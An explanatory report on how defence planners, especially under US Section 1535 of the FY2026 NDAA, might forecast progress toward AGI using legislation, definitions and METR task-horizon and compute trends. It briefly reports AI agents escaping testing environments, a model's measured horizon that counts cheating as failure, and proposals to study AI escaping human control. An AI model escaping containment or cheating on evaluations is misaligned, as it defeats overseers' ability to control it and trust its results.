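# Forecasting Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence for Defence Planning

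## What defence planners mean by AGI and by a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies now have to estimate when it might arrive, which technologies might bring it about and how far rival states have got. In the United States this is now a legal duty under Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorizes spending. The section requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report.

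Planning for AI is difficult because it changes over months, while armed forces change over years. A new warship or combat aircraft commonly takes more than a decade to go from requirement to service, and the officers who will command brigades in 2040 are already in uniform. Staffs have to write doctrine, teach it and rehearse it before it changes how a unit fights. Even a purchasing rule can take years to take effect. The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act restricts the Pentagon's purchases of advanced batteries with certain foreign parts, but the restrictions begin in phases in 2028, 2029 and 2031, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

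*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later the leading models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematics Olympiad. Official expectations also shifted. The paper quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." By 2025 she expected this to happen in 2026.

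A ministry can't avoid taking a view on AI progress. If it orders a crewed aircraft for delivery in 2038 without considering AI, it has in effect assumed that AI will matter little to air combat by then.

### Frontier models, agents and neuromorphic computing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-3, for example, was a frontier model in 2020 but is now far less capable than the leading models. Developers train frontier models on very large collections of text, code and images, and a single model can then translate, write software and answer questions in biology.

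An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. Most agents run a frontier model in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. An agent assigned to find a flaw in a supply database might write a test program, run it, read the error message and try again, continuing for hours.

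Neuromorphic computing uses hardware and algorithms modelled on nerve cells. These systems typically compute with brief spikes and keep memory next to processing, whereas a conventional computer uses much of its energy moving data between the two. Their low power use makes them attractive for defence, for instance on a drone or a satellite, but whether the approach leads toward AGI is much less certain.

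### Three definitions of AGI

Congress did not define AGI in Section 1535. Kraus points out that an earlier version of the bill defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and that the enacted text dropped this definition. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, the committee's remit also includes systems "approaching" AGI. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can say how close a system is to it.

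Leaving the term open lets the committee's members choose a definition that suits their purpose. A definition tied to the tests of 2025 might also have been outdated by the time they reported. But if the members don't choose a definition, each can use the same term while answering a different question, and Congress will have no way to check the answer later.

A second definition comes from a proposed addition to the following year's defence bill. The North Carolina congressman Pat Harrigan (2026), in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, defined AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. Most of these are capabilities a defence ministry would fear in an adversary's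 hands. The definition sets a high standard by comparing systems with experts, but it covers a narrow range of domains. The word "including" leaves unclear whether a system must match experts in every listed domain or only in a good number of them, and it is hard to say who the human expert would be for model autonomy and self-improvement.

Negele and colleagues define AGI in a third way, as AI systems "matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work". This definition compares AI with people in general across the whole economy, including accountancy, teaching, logistics, management and law. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute the term AGI, and that some avoid it or prefer "transformative AI".

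A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose that in 2028 a company finishes an agent that breaks into well-defended networks as well as the best human teams do. It also solves weapons-related problems in chemistry, biology and nuclear physics at expert level, persuades people as skilfully as a professional negotiator, designs the experiments that improve its own successor, and works for a week without supervision. But it loses track of projects that last for months, and it does badly at work that depends on unwritten knowledge, such as running a repair depot or managing a sales team. Suppose also that its successors take until 2033 to become good enough at these things to do most paid cognitive work.

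| Definition | Standard of comparison | Work that counts | Date of AGI in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | None | None stated | Whatever the committee decides |
| Harrigan | Human experts | A wide variety of domains, with weapons, cyber offence and self-improvement among them | 2028 |
| Negele and colleagues | Humans | Most economically useful cognitive work | 2033 |

Even a forecaster with perfect foresight would therefore give two dates five years apart. AGI could instead arrive first under the economic definition if developers remove knowledge of pathogens and explosives from their training data, because a model might then do most office work while failing several items on Harrigan's list. The wording that Congress dropped could give the earliest date of all, since somebody could argue that a system has the "potential" to match people well before it does.

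These gaps matter more because machine abilities rise unevenly. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where models do very well if data is clean, abundant and machine-readable, as in coding and formal mathematics, and often poorly if work depends on tacit knowledge or planning over long periods. Their examples from 2025 include a model that could sometimes automate hours of a junior programmer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Particular failures like that one can become outdated quickly, but the unevenness behind them makes the definitions diverge. It is also a reason for planners to forecast each ability they care about separately, with its own date. Harrigan's amendment goes some way in this direction. Besides the single definition, it would have the Pentagon keep an internal set of AGI "tiers", described by capabilities such as advanced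 cyber operations and strategic deception, to guide what intelligence agencies collect and what the department buys.

### "Super intelligence" in US official language

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". In research and industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, a level beyond AGI. But the order gives the term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, including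 software that predicts when an army truck will need a new gearbox.

The Pentagon followed on 13 November, renaming the office that runs its main AI programmes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. The department said in its announcement, reprinted by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. Vincent (2026) writes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no technological milestone and changes no existing regulation.

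So when an American official writes in late 2026 that a command has fielded "super intelligence", the reader can't tell from the term how capable the system is. Giella found "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" side by side on the websites of several departments, and quotes the California congressman Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that are near or past the old, demanding threshold. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that statutes still use "artificial intelligence" and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. That may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. In the meantime, the order covers reports, so the Steering Committee's staff may have to call ordinary AI "super intelligence" and find another name for what Congress asked them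 about.

### Forecast, scenario, warning and technology watch

Officials often use "forecast" for any statement about the future. In the stricter sense, a forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a set date. For example, a forecaster might write, "There is a 30 per cent chance that by 31 December 2030 an AI agent will, without human help, break into a test network that professional teams need a week to enter." When the date comes, somebody can check whether it happened. One result proves little, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often, but after a hundred such forecasts a forecaster has a record that others can score.

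Many well-known statements about AGI fall short of this. The year von der Leyen named is nearly over, but no one can tell whether her expectation was right, because "approach human reasoning" doesn't specify a test. Negele and colleagues give a definition and a window, 2030 to 2040 or potentially earlier, but no probability.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, normally without a probability. For example, a scenario might describe a rival's agents shutting down the cranes at two ports during a blockade in 2029, while the defending government cannot tell whether it is facing an attack or a software fault. A good scenario can expose a weakness in a plan even if the events never happen. Reading it as a forecast is dangerous because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before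 it, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

A warning is a claim that a danger is closer or more likely than current plans assume, and that decision-makers should act now. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, issued one when he wrote that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. People who issue warnings usually accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. A warning can also prove wrong because the government acted on it and averted the danger. For both reasons it would be unfair to grade warnings like forecasts, though an agency that never counts its false alarms will have trouble knowing when to believe the next warning.

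Technology watch, or horizon scanning, is the regular search of research and industry for developments that may matter to defence. Harrigan's amendment, for example, proposes a Pentagon cell that would continuously monitor China's progress toward AGI and keep a database of programmes, key people and supply chains. With its access to classified reporting, the cell would also be doing intelligence work. Technology watch describes the present and does not predict dates. It helps forecasters by finding facts that should change their probabilities, such as a new chip that runs the same model on a tenth of the power.

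### The evidence a forecast can use

Planners have five main kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Measured trends in capability and computing power indicate how fast AI is improving and where it would stand in a given year if the pace held. Planners use technology watch to look for hardware or methods that could make progress faster or slower than the trend. Expert judgement, gathered through surveys and forecasting tournaments, provides a probability that takes all of this into account, including what nobody can measure. Intelligence on rivals covers how far other states have got, which public data shows only in part. Unlike the other four, scenarios and exercises help planners examine what a government would do in a given future and which of its plans would fail.

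## The laws and orders that ask for the forecast

Section 1535, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the Steering Committee six duties. One is to analyse where AI is heading. The other five depend on that analysis, because the committee can't write a policy or a budget for future systems without some idea of what they will do and when they will arrive.

### Who sits on the committee

The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking officer. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives seats to eleven other officials: the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. The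 secretary of defense can add people from elsewhere in the department and from regional innovation centres.

These officials control much of the Pentagon's money and most of its weapons programmes, so they can act on a forecast they believe. But none of them is a professional forecaster, and Congress did not require them to consult AI developers or outside forecasters. Congress also gave no seat to the under secretary for policy, whose office drafts the national defence strategy, or to the commanders who would fight with the new systems. The secretary could appoint people to fill these gaps.

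### What the committee has to forecast and plan

The forecasting duty is to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and enabling technologies that could lead to AGI, "across multiple time horizons". Congress listed four possible routes: current and emerging models, including frontier and world models; agentic algorithms; neuromorphic computing; and applications of cognitive science. A world model learns to predict how an action will change its surroundings, so a robot, for example, can try out a movement in the model before making it. Applying cognitive science means using ideas about human memory, attention or learning to design better algorithms.

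The list also includes new microchip designs and the infrastructure to run new systems at the scale the department expects, which would include data centres and electricity. Any route might need both. Congress did not name the automation of AI research, though this could bring every other date forward. The committee can add it, because the list ends with any other technologies the committee considers appropriate.

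Section 1535 doesn't set time horizons for the forecast, ask for probabilities, or specify who should make the forecast that the committee analyses. A few pages on where AI seems to be heading in the near, medium and long term would probably satisfy the law, although nobody could score their accuracy afterwards. The committee could go further and publish probabilities that AI will have particular abilities by particular dates.

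Two of the committee's duties concern US adversaries, though Congress named no country. The committee must assess how these adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine might develop, including any pursuit of AGI. The three can diverge, since a country with weaker models might still put them into its headquarters sooner. The committee must also analyse the threats that follow and develop options for countering them.

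The committee must also write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist now. A model released three months after the committee finishes may be beyond what its members had in mind, and the department may be using it three months after that. A policy based on abilities, such as one requiring extra tests for any agent that can work unsupervised for a week, should last longer than one written around particular models.

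The committee must also study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders, covering technology, doctrine, training and resources. If an AI agent could draft in ten minutes a supply plan that now takes a large staff two days, the commander would need fewer planners but more people who could recognise a bad plan. The service would have to start training those people years in advance, with the number of years depending on the forecast.

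The last duty is a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. It has to cover:

- guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making", as far as practical
- the effects on commanders, including whether people can override the AI
- broad needs for money, personnel and infrastructure
- measurable goals that the department can use in its budget decisions

The law mentions mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. Commanders can do this because they have trained with their subordinates and know roughly how they will behave. They may not know how an AI agent will behave if its developer updated it last week.

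### The report and the end date

The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part, though Congress set no date for this. Much of the evidence on frontier models and chips is already public, so outsiders may be able to check that part of the analysis. The assessment of rivals is more likely to be in the annex.

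The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due. A forecast useful for planning a warship or a training system will mostly concern later years, so the committee will have ended before the forecast can be fully checked. If the report gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will have some ability by the end of 2030, another office will have to check whether it does, and Congress has not given any office that job.

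### How the law differs from the Senate bill

Section 1535 grew out of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. Both texts set the same membership, report deadline and end date, and their lists of technologies are nearly identical in wording, but the duties changed more.

| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
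| AI progress | "Current trajectory" of technologies that would support AGI | "Forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, over several time horizons |
| Rivals | Their path toward achieving AGI | Their possible paths in using AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Policy for systems beyond today's | Not required | Required |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | For adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI, with attention to human override |
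| Resources | Needs, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, personnel and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Included | None |

The committee could have met the Senate bill's first duty by describing the state of agents or neuromorphic chips and the direction of recent work. The enacted wording requires it to look ahead to more than one date, which is much more useful to a planner, even though the answers will be less certain.

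Congress also widened the subject from AGI to advanced AI in general, which makes the committee useful even if AGI is decades away. For example, a rival might ignore AGI and put ordinary agents into every headquarters and repair depot. The law's question about rivals covers that case, which S. 2604's would have missed. But the wider scope also makes it easier for the members to avoid the harder subject of AGI. They could fill most of a report with advice on adopting next year's models and give AGI a few paragraphs.

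### A House proposal for a standing office

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, a Michigan congressman, proposed a different design in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). The secretary of defense would have chosen one office to lead a ten-year initiative on advanced AI. The office would have described its organisation and first objectives to Congress within 90 days, then reported its findings every 180 days. Congress would have received nearly twenty reports over ten years, compared with the single report the Steering Committee must submit.

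Moolenaar was also much more specific about evidence. The office would have had to interview AI developers and visit their sites to anticipate what their systems would be able to do. On China, it would have had to identify the leading developers, most essential researchers and most critical data centres, and the best ways to detect and disrupt advanced AI projects. It would also have studied how AI systems might escape human control, and whether the government could spot early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

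The main advantage of this design for forecasting is that an office that reports twice a year can revise its probabilities as new models appear, and readers can compare each report with earlier ones. The weakness is that the head of one office can warn the Navy that its plans for 2035 look outdated, but is less able to change them than the vice chief of naval operations. Congress chose the Senate's approach, which relies on senior people and a single report.

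### Can the committee do the job?

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that seniority will be enough. Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and depending on when it starts, it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to less powerful subordinates, who might draft a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. They also note that such committees sometimes do more to send Congress a signal than to start serious work.

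Some delegation would probably improve the forecast. A vice chief of staff doesn't have time to learn why two benchmarks give different results, and a few good analysts working full-time would produce better numbers than thirteen senior officials meeting once a quarter. But if the officials never argue about those numbers, they could sign the report without changing any of their own plans.

Basumallik and colleagues also give reasons for hope. Programmes inside the Pentagon compete fiercely for money and attention, and a legal deadline can force leaders to deal with a subject they would otherwise neglect. The department has used similar committees to spur work on software modernization and autonomous systems. The eleven months after the report could matter more than the report if the committee's members use that time to update their policies and put them into practice. Congress set no further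 deadlines for that period, so lawmakers would have to keep up the pressure themselves. Senator Jim Banks had already asked for a staff briefing in March 2026.

It is unclear whether the committee has met. The law required the secretary to establish it by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues write that, as of 30 June, no public materials showed whether he had done so on time or whether the committee had held a meeting. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a meeting since. The law doesn't require the department to tell anyone, so this isn't strong evidence of inaction. But if the committee first met in September and then kept to the legal minimum, it would meet only twice before the deadline.

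### The Harrigan amendment

Pat Harrigan's amendment of June 2026, which revived much of Moolenaar's text, would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon, under the chief digital and AI officer and with no end date. The initiative would have studied what AGI would mean for national security, analysed competition with China and other adversaries, and developed countermeasures to their military AI.

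The proposed AGI tiers and the cell for tracking rivals could together have produced checkable forecasts. The cell would have written classified assessments at least once a year, and its database would have included "assessed capability timelines" for Chinese military AI programmes. Suppose one tier meant an agent able to break into a well-defended network without human help. The cell could have estimated China's chance of reaching that tier by the end of 2028, and later intelligence could have shown whether it did. This would only work if each tier came with a test, which the amendment did not require.

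Harrigan also set out how the findings would reach commanders. The initiative would run wargames and tabletop exercises (structured discussions in which officials work through an invented crisis) to find where advanced AI might upset existing operational plans. It would then write response plans, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in an emergency, and identify any powers or staff the department lacked. Within a year of enactment, the chief digital and AI officer would have to produce a plan for incorporating the findings into contingency plans, campaign plans and the plans that allocate forces around the world, a step that has no equivalent in Section 1535.

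The amendment partly addressed the staffing problem. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would also spend at least 90 days at a time with leading AI laboratories and companies. Every general and admiral would take a course that covered the "projected trajectory" of AGI. The officer in charge would have to set measurable benchmarks for each duty and explain any that the office missed. But Harrigan did not authorize any extra money for this, so the office would have had to find it elsewhere.

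One provision could have made public forecasting harder. It would have required the Pentagon to define AI capabilities too dangerous for adversaries to acquire and to work out how to stop them spreading. Harrigan suggested drawing on the Energy Department's practices for Restricted Data, the legal category that protects nuclear weapons secrets. Similar rules for frontier models might keep important methods from rivals, but they might also hide some of the test results that outside forecasters use.

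The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Harrigan had offered his amendment for subtitle B of Title II, which deals with research and development. That subtitle of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a framework for assessing future quantum computing programmes and a pilot on data security for AI systems, but AGI appears in none of its headings. Some of his ideas may still have survived, since negotiators can move a proposal to another part of a bill. Section 1535 is in Title XV of the previous year's act.

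### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, but the force has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

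The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this period began on 15 October, when the members adopted their charter. It therefore ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the Steering Committee's deadline.

At the same meeting the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. All three overlap with the Steering Committee's work on threats, guardrails and human override, and Michael's Pentagon post gives him a seat on both bodies. But the study is about risk and does not cover when AGI might arrive or which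 technologies could lead to it. The task force also deals with the whole country, including consumers and religious organisations, while the committee deals with the armed forces.

The task force may have better access to AI companies. In December the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If the auditors share their findings with the government, officials could learn about unreleased systems, which would be valuable evidence for any forecast. But the companies have a reason to be careful about what they disclose, because Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their testing environments.

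Section 1535 doesn't require the committee to share its forecast with the task force or to use the task force's findings, so the two bodies could easily assume different rates of progress. The White House might then plan its cyber defences for agents it expects in 2028, while the Pentagon sets its training budget as if the same agents will arrive in 2032.

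## Extending measured trends in AI capability and computing power

Two government offices using the same test results can differ by years on when they expect the same AI agents to arrive, because they assume different rates of progress. The best-known way to measure that rate is to track the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length here means the working time a human would need. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper and has since tested newer models and added harder tasks.

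### How METR measures a task horizon

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is:

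p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here T is the length of the task, H is the 50 per cent task horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, that chance is one half.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Suppose b is 1 and the 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours. The agent would then succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes. A commander who needs better than even odds would care more about the shorter horizons. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, since its 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar.

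A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents that finish a task usually do so several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

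METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that this exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the measurements using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that update, which predates a correction METR made to its model in March. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a METR evaluation (2026).

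| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

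The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the trend's start date. METR's January update gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the update's new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a similar acceleration in its own index of benchmark scores, which grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before.

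Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Extending the line

If the pace holds, the horizon after t months is:

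H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

If the length of task that agents can handle starts at H0 hours and doubles every d months, it reaches H0 × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. Over 24 months, it would grow 64-fold (2^6) with a doubling time of four months, or about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) with a doubling time of seven months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, agents would therefore handle tasks of about 770 hours (19 working weeks) by February 2028 on the faster trend, and about 130 hours (just over three working weeks) on the slower one.

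A planner can also rearrange the formula to find how long agents will take to reach a given horizon: d × log2(target/H0). Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, for example, takes 7.4 doublings. Agents would get there in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months and in the first half of 2030 if it doubles every seven.

A navy that orders radar jammers now for delivery in early 2029 has to write the specification before it can know whether the faster or the slower trend will hold. If the faster trend holds, agents will by then be able to complete three years' worth of programming as a single task. A rival could have agents rewrite its radar software whenever it learned how the jammers worked, so the navy would want jammers with spare computing power and software that it could replace within days. If the slower trend holds, agents will be able to complete about ten weeks'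 worth of programming as a single task. They could still help the navy's programmers a great deal, but an ordinary schedule of software updates might be good enough.

The formula becomes much less useful over longer periods. Five years after February 2026, it gives a task length of a little over two working years if the length doubles every seven months, and almost 200 working years if it doubles every four. A planner can't specify equipment for both, and few planners would believe the second figure.

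Errors in the starting point affect forecasts less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower.

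The chart's units may also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises. Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025, which may partly account for the doubling time since 2023. Epoch's index is some evidence against this, because its growth also sped up and it doesn't use METR's human times.

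### How one trend forecast did

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

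METR's task suite from January can't settle whether the forecast was right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An extrapolation from other benchmarks suggests that the forecast was too low. It puts the best model's time horizon at 26.7 hours by 1 September at an 80 per cent success rate, and the 50 per cent horizon would have been longer. This is only one forecast, but underestimates are the errors that matter most for a ministry that has assumed the slower trend.

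### Chips, cost and electricity

A task horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how many agents a command could run at once, so it doesn't help with the infrastructure that Section 1535 requires the Steering Committee to consider. Epoch AI's estimates of chips, costs and data centres provide much of the missing information.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in a surge that Epoch AI found after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The total computing power in use has grown faster than recent sales, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

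The formula works for these quantities too.

| Quantity | Recent pace | Change over 24 months if the pace holds |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon, trend since 2023 | Doubles about every 4 months | 64-fold rise |
| Task horizon, trend since 2019 | Doubles about every 7 months | 11-fold rise |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold a year | 6-fold rise |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold a year | 21-fold rise |
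| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 11-fold rise |
| Cost of running a model at fixed performance | Falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year | 81-fold to 810,000-fold fall |

A command whose share of capacity can run 1,000 agents today could run about 21,000 in two years if its share stayed the same, which is a strong assumption for most countries. Negele and colleagues estimate that the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5 per cent, leaving about 20 per cent for China and everyone else. A European ministry might have to rent its agents from American companies when the Pentagon also wants them.

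Because costs fall quickly, a planner's assumption that only large states can afford an ability may hold for just a year or two after the ability first appears. Epoch AI's range is wide because the rate of decline depends on the level of performance it tracks. Even at the slowest rate, a cyber operation that needed $1 million of computing would cost about $12,000 two years later.

Electricity use is easier to measure than most trends in AI. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By July 2026, the largest data centre Epoch knew of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for two years and chips became no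 more efficient, one site would need about 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Chips will become more efficient, which would lower that figure, but a base commander who wants a data centre still has to request the grid connection years in advance.

### From trends to a view of AGI

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the first two years of tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects tested as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

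The institute's tests are much more relevant to a defence ministry than a general programming score. The tests of safeguards are especially useful, because an ability is more dangerous if anyone can get a model to use it. But the results begin in late 2023, so they cover only a period of fast progress and can't show whether that pace is unusual. The institute also doesn't use them to estimate when AGI will arrive.

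Negele and colleagues first gather the dates that expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models give for AGI, then check whether limits on computing power, data or algorithmic progress would make an early date implausible. Computing power for training has grown about fivefold a year, training data about 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so each year developers need a third as much computing power for the same result. Multiplying computing power by efficiency gives about a 15-fold rise a year in what a training run can achieve. Growth in data doesn't multiply this further, because training on more data is one way developers use the extra computing power.

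Negele and colleagues find no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030 and settle on a window of 2030 to 2040 or earlier. The trends only partly support this conclusion. A 15-fold rise each year for five years comes to about 760,000-fold, but nobody knows whether AGI needs a thousand times more than today's models or a billion times more. The lack of an obstacle makes an early date possible but not necessarily likely. The dates come mostly from expert judgement and models. Negele and colleagues also included nothing published after November 2025, so they missed a year in which the measured horizon at least doubled.

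Their advice on how to read a trend has held up better. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many commentators found it disappointing and some declared that AI progress had stalled. Negele and colleagues point out that its scores on several benchmarks were on trend, and that smaller releases in between had obscured how far it was ahead of GPT-4. A defence staff that revised its plans after each product launch would have wrongly slowed its preparations.

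### Military work is messier than the tests

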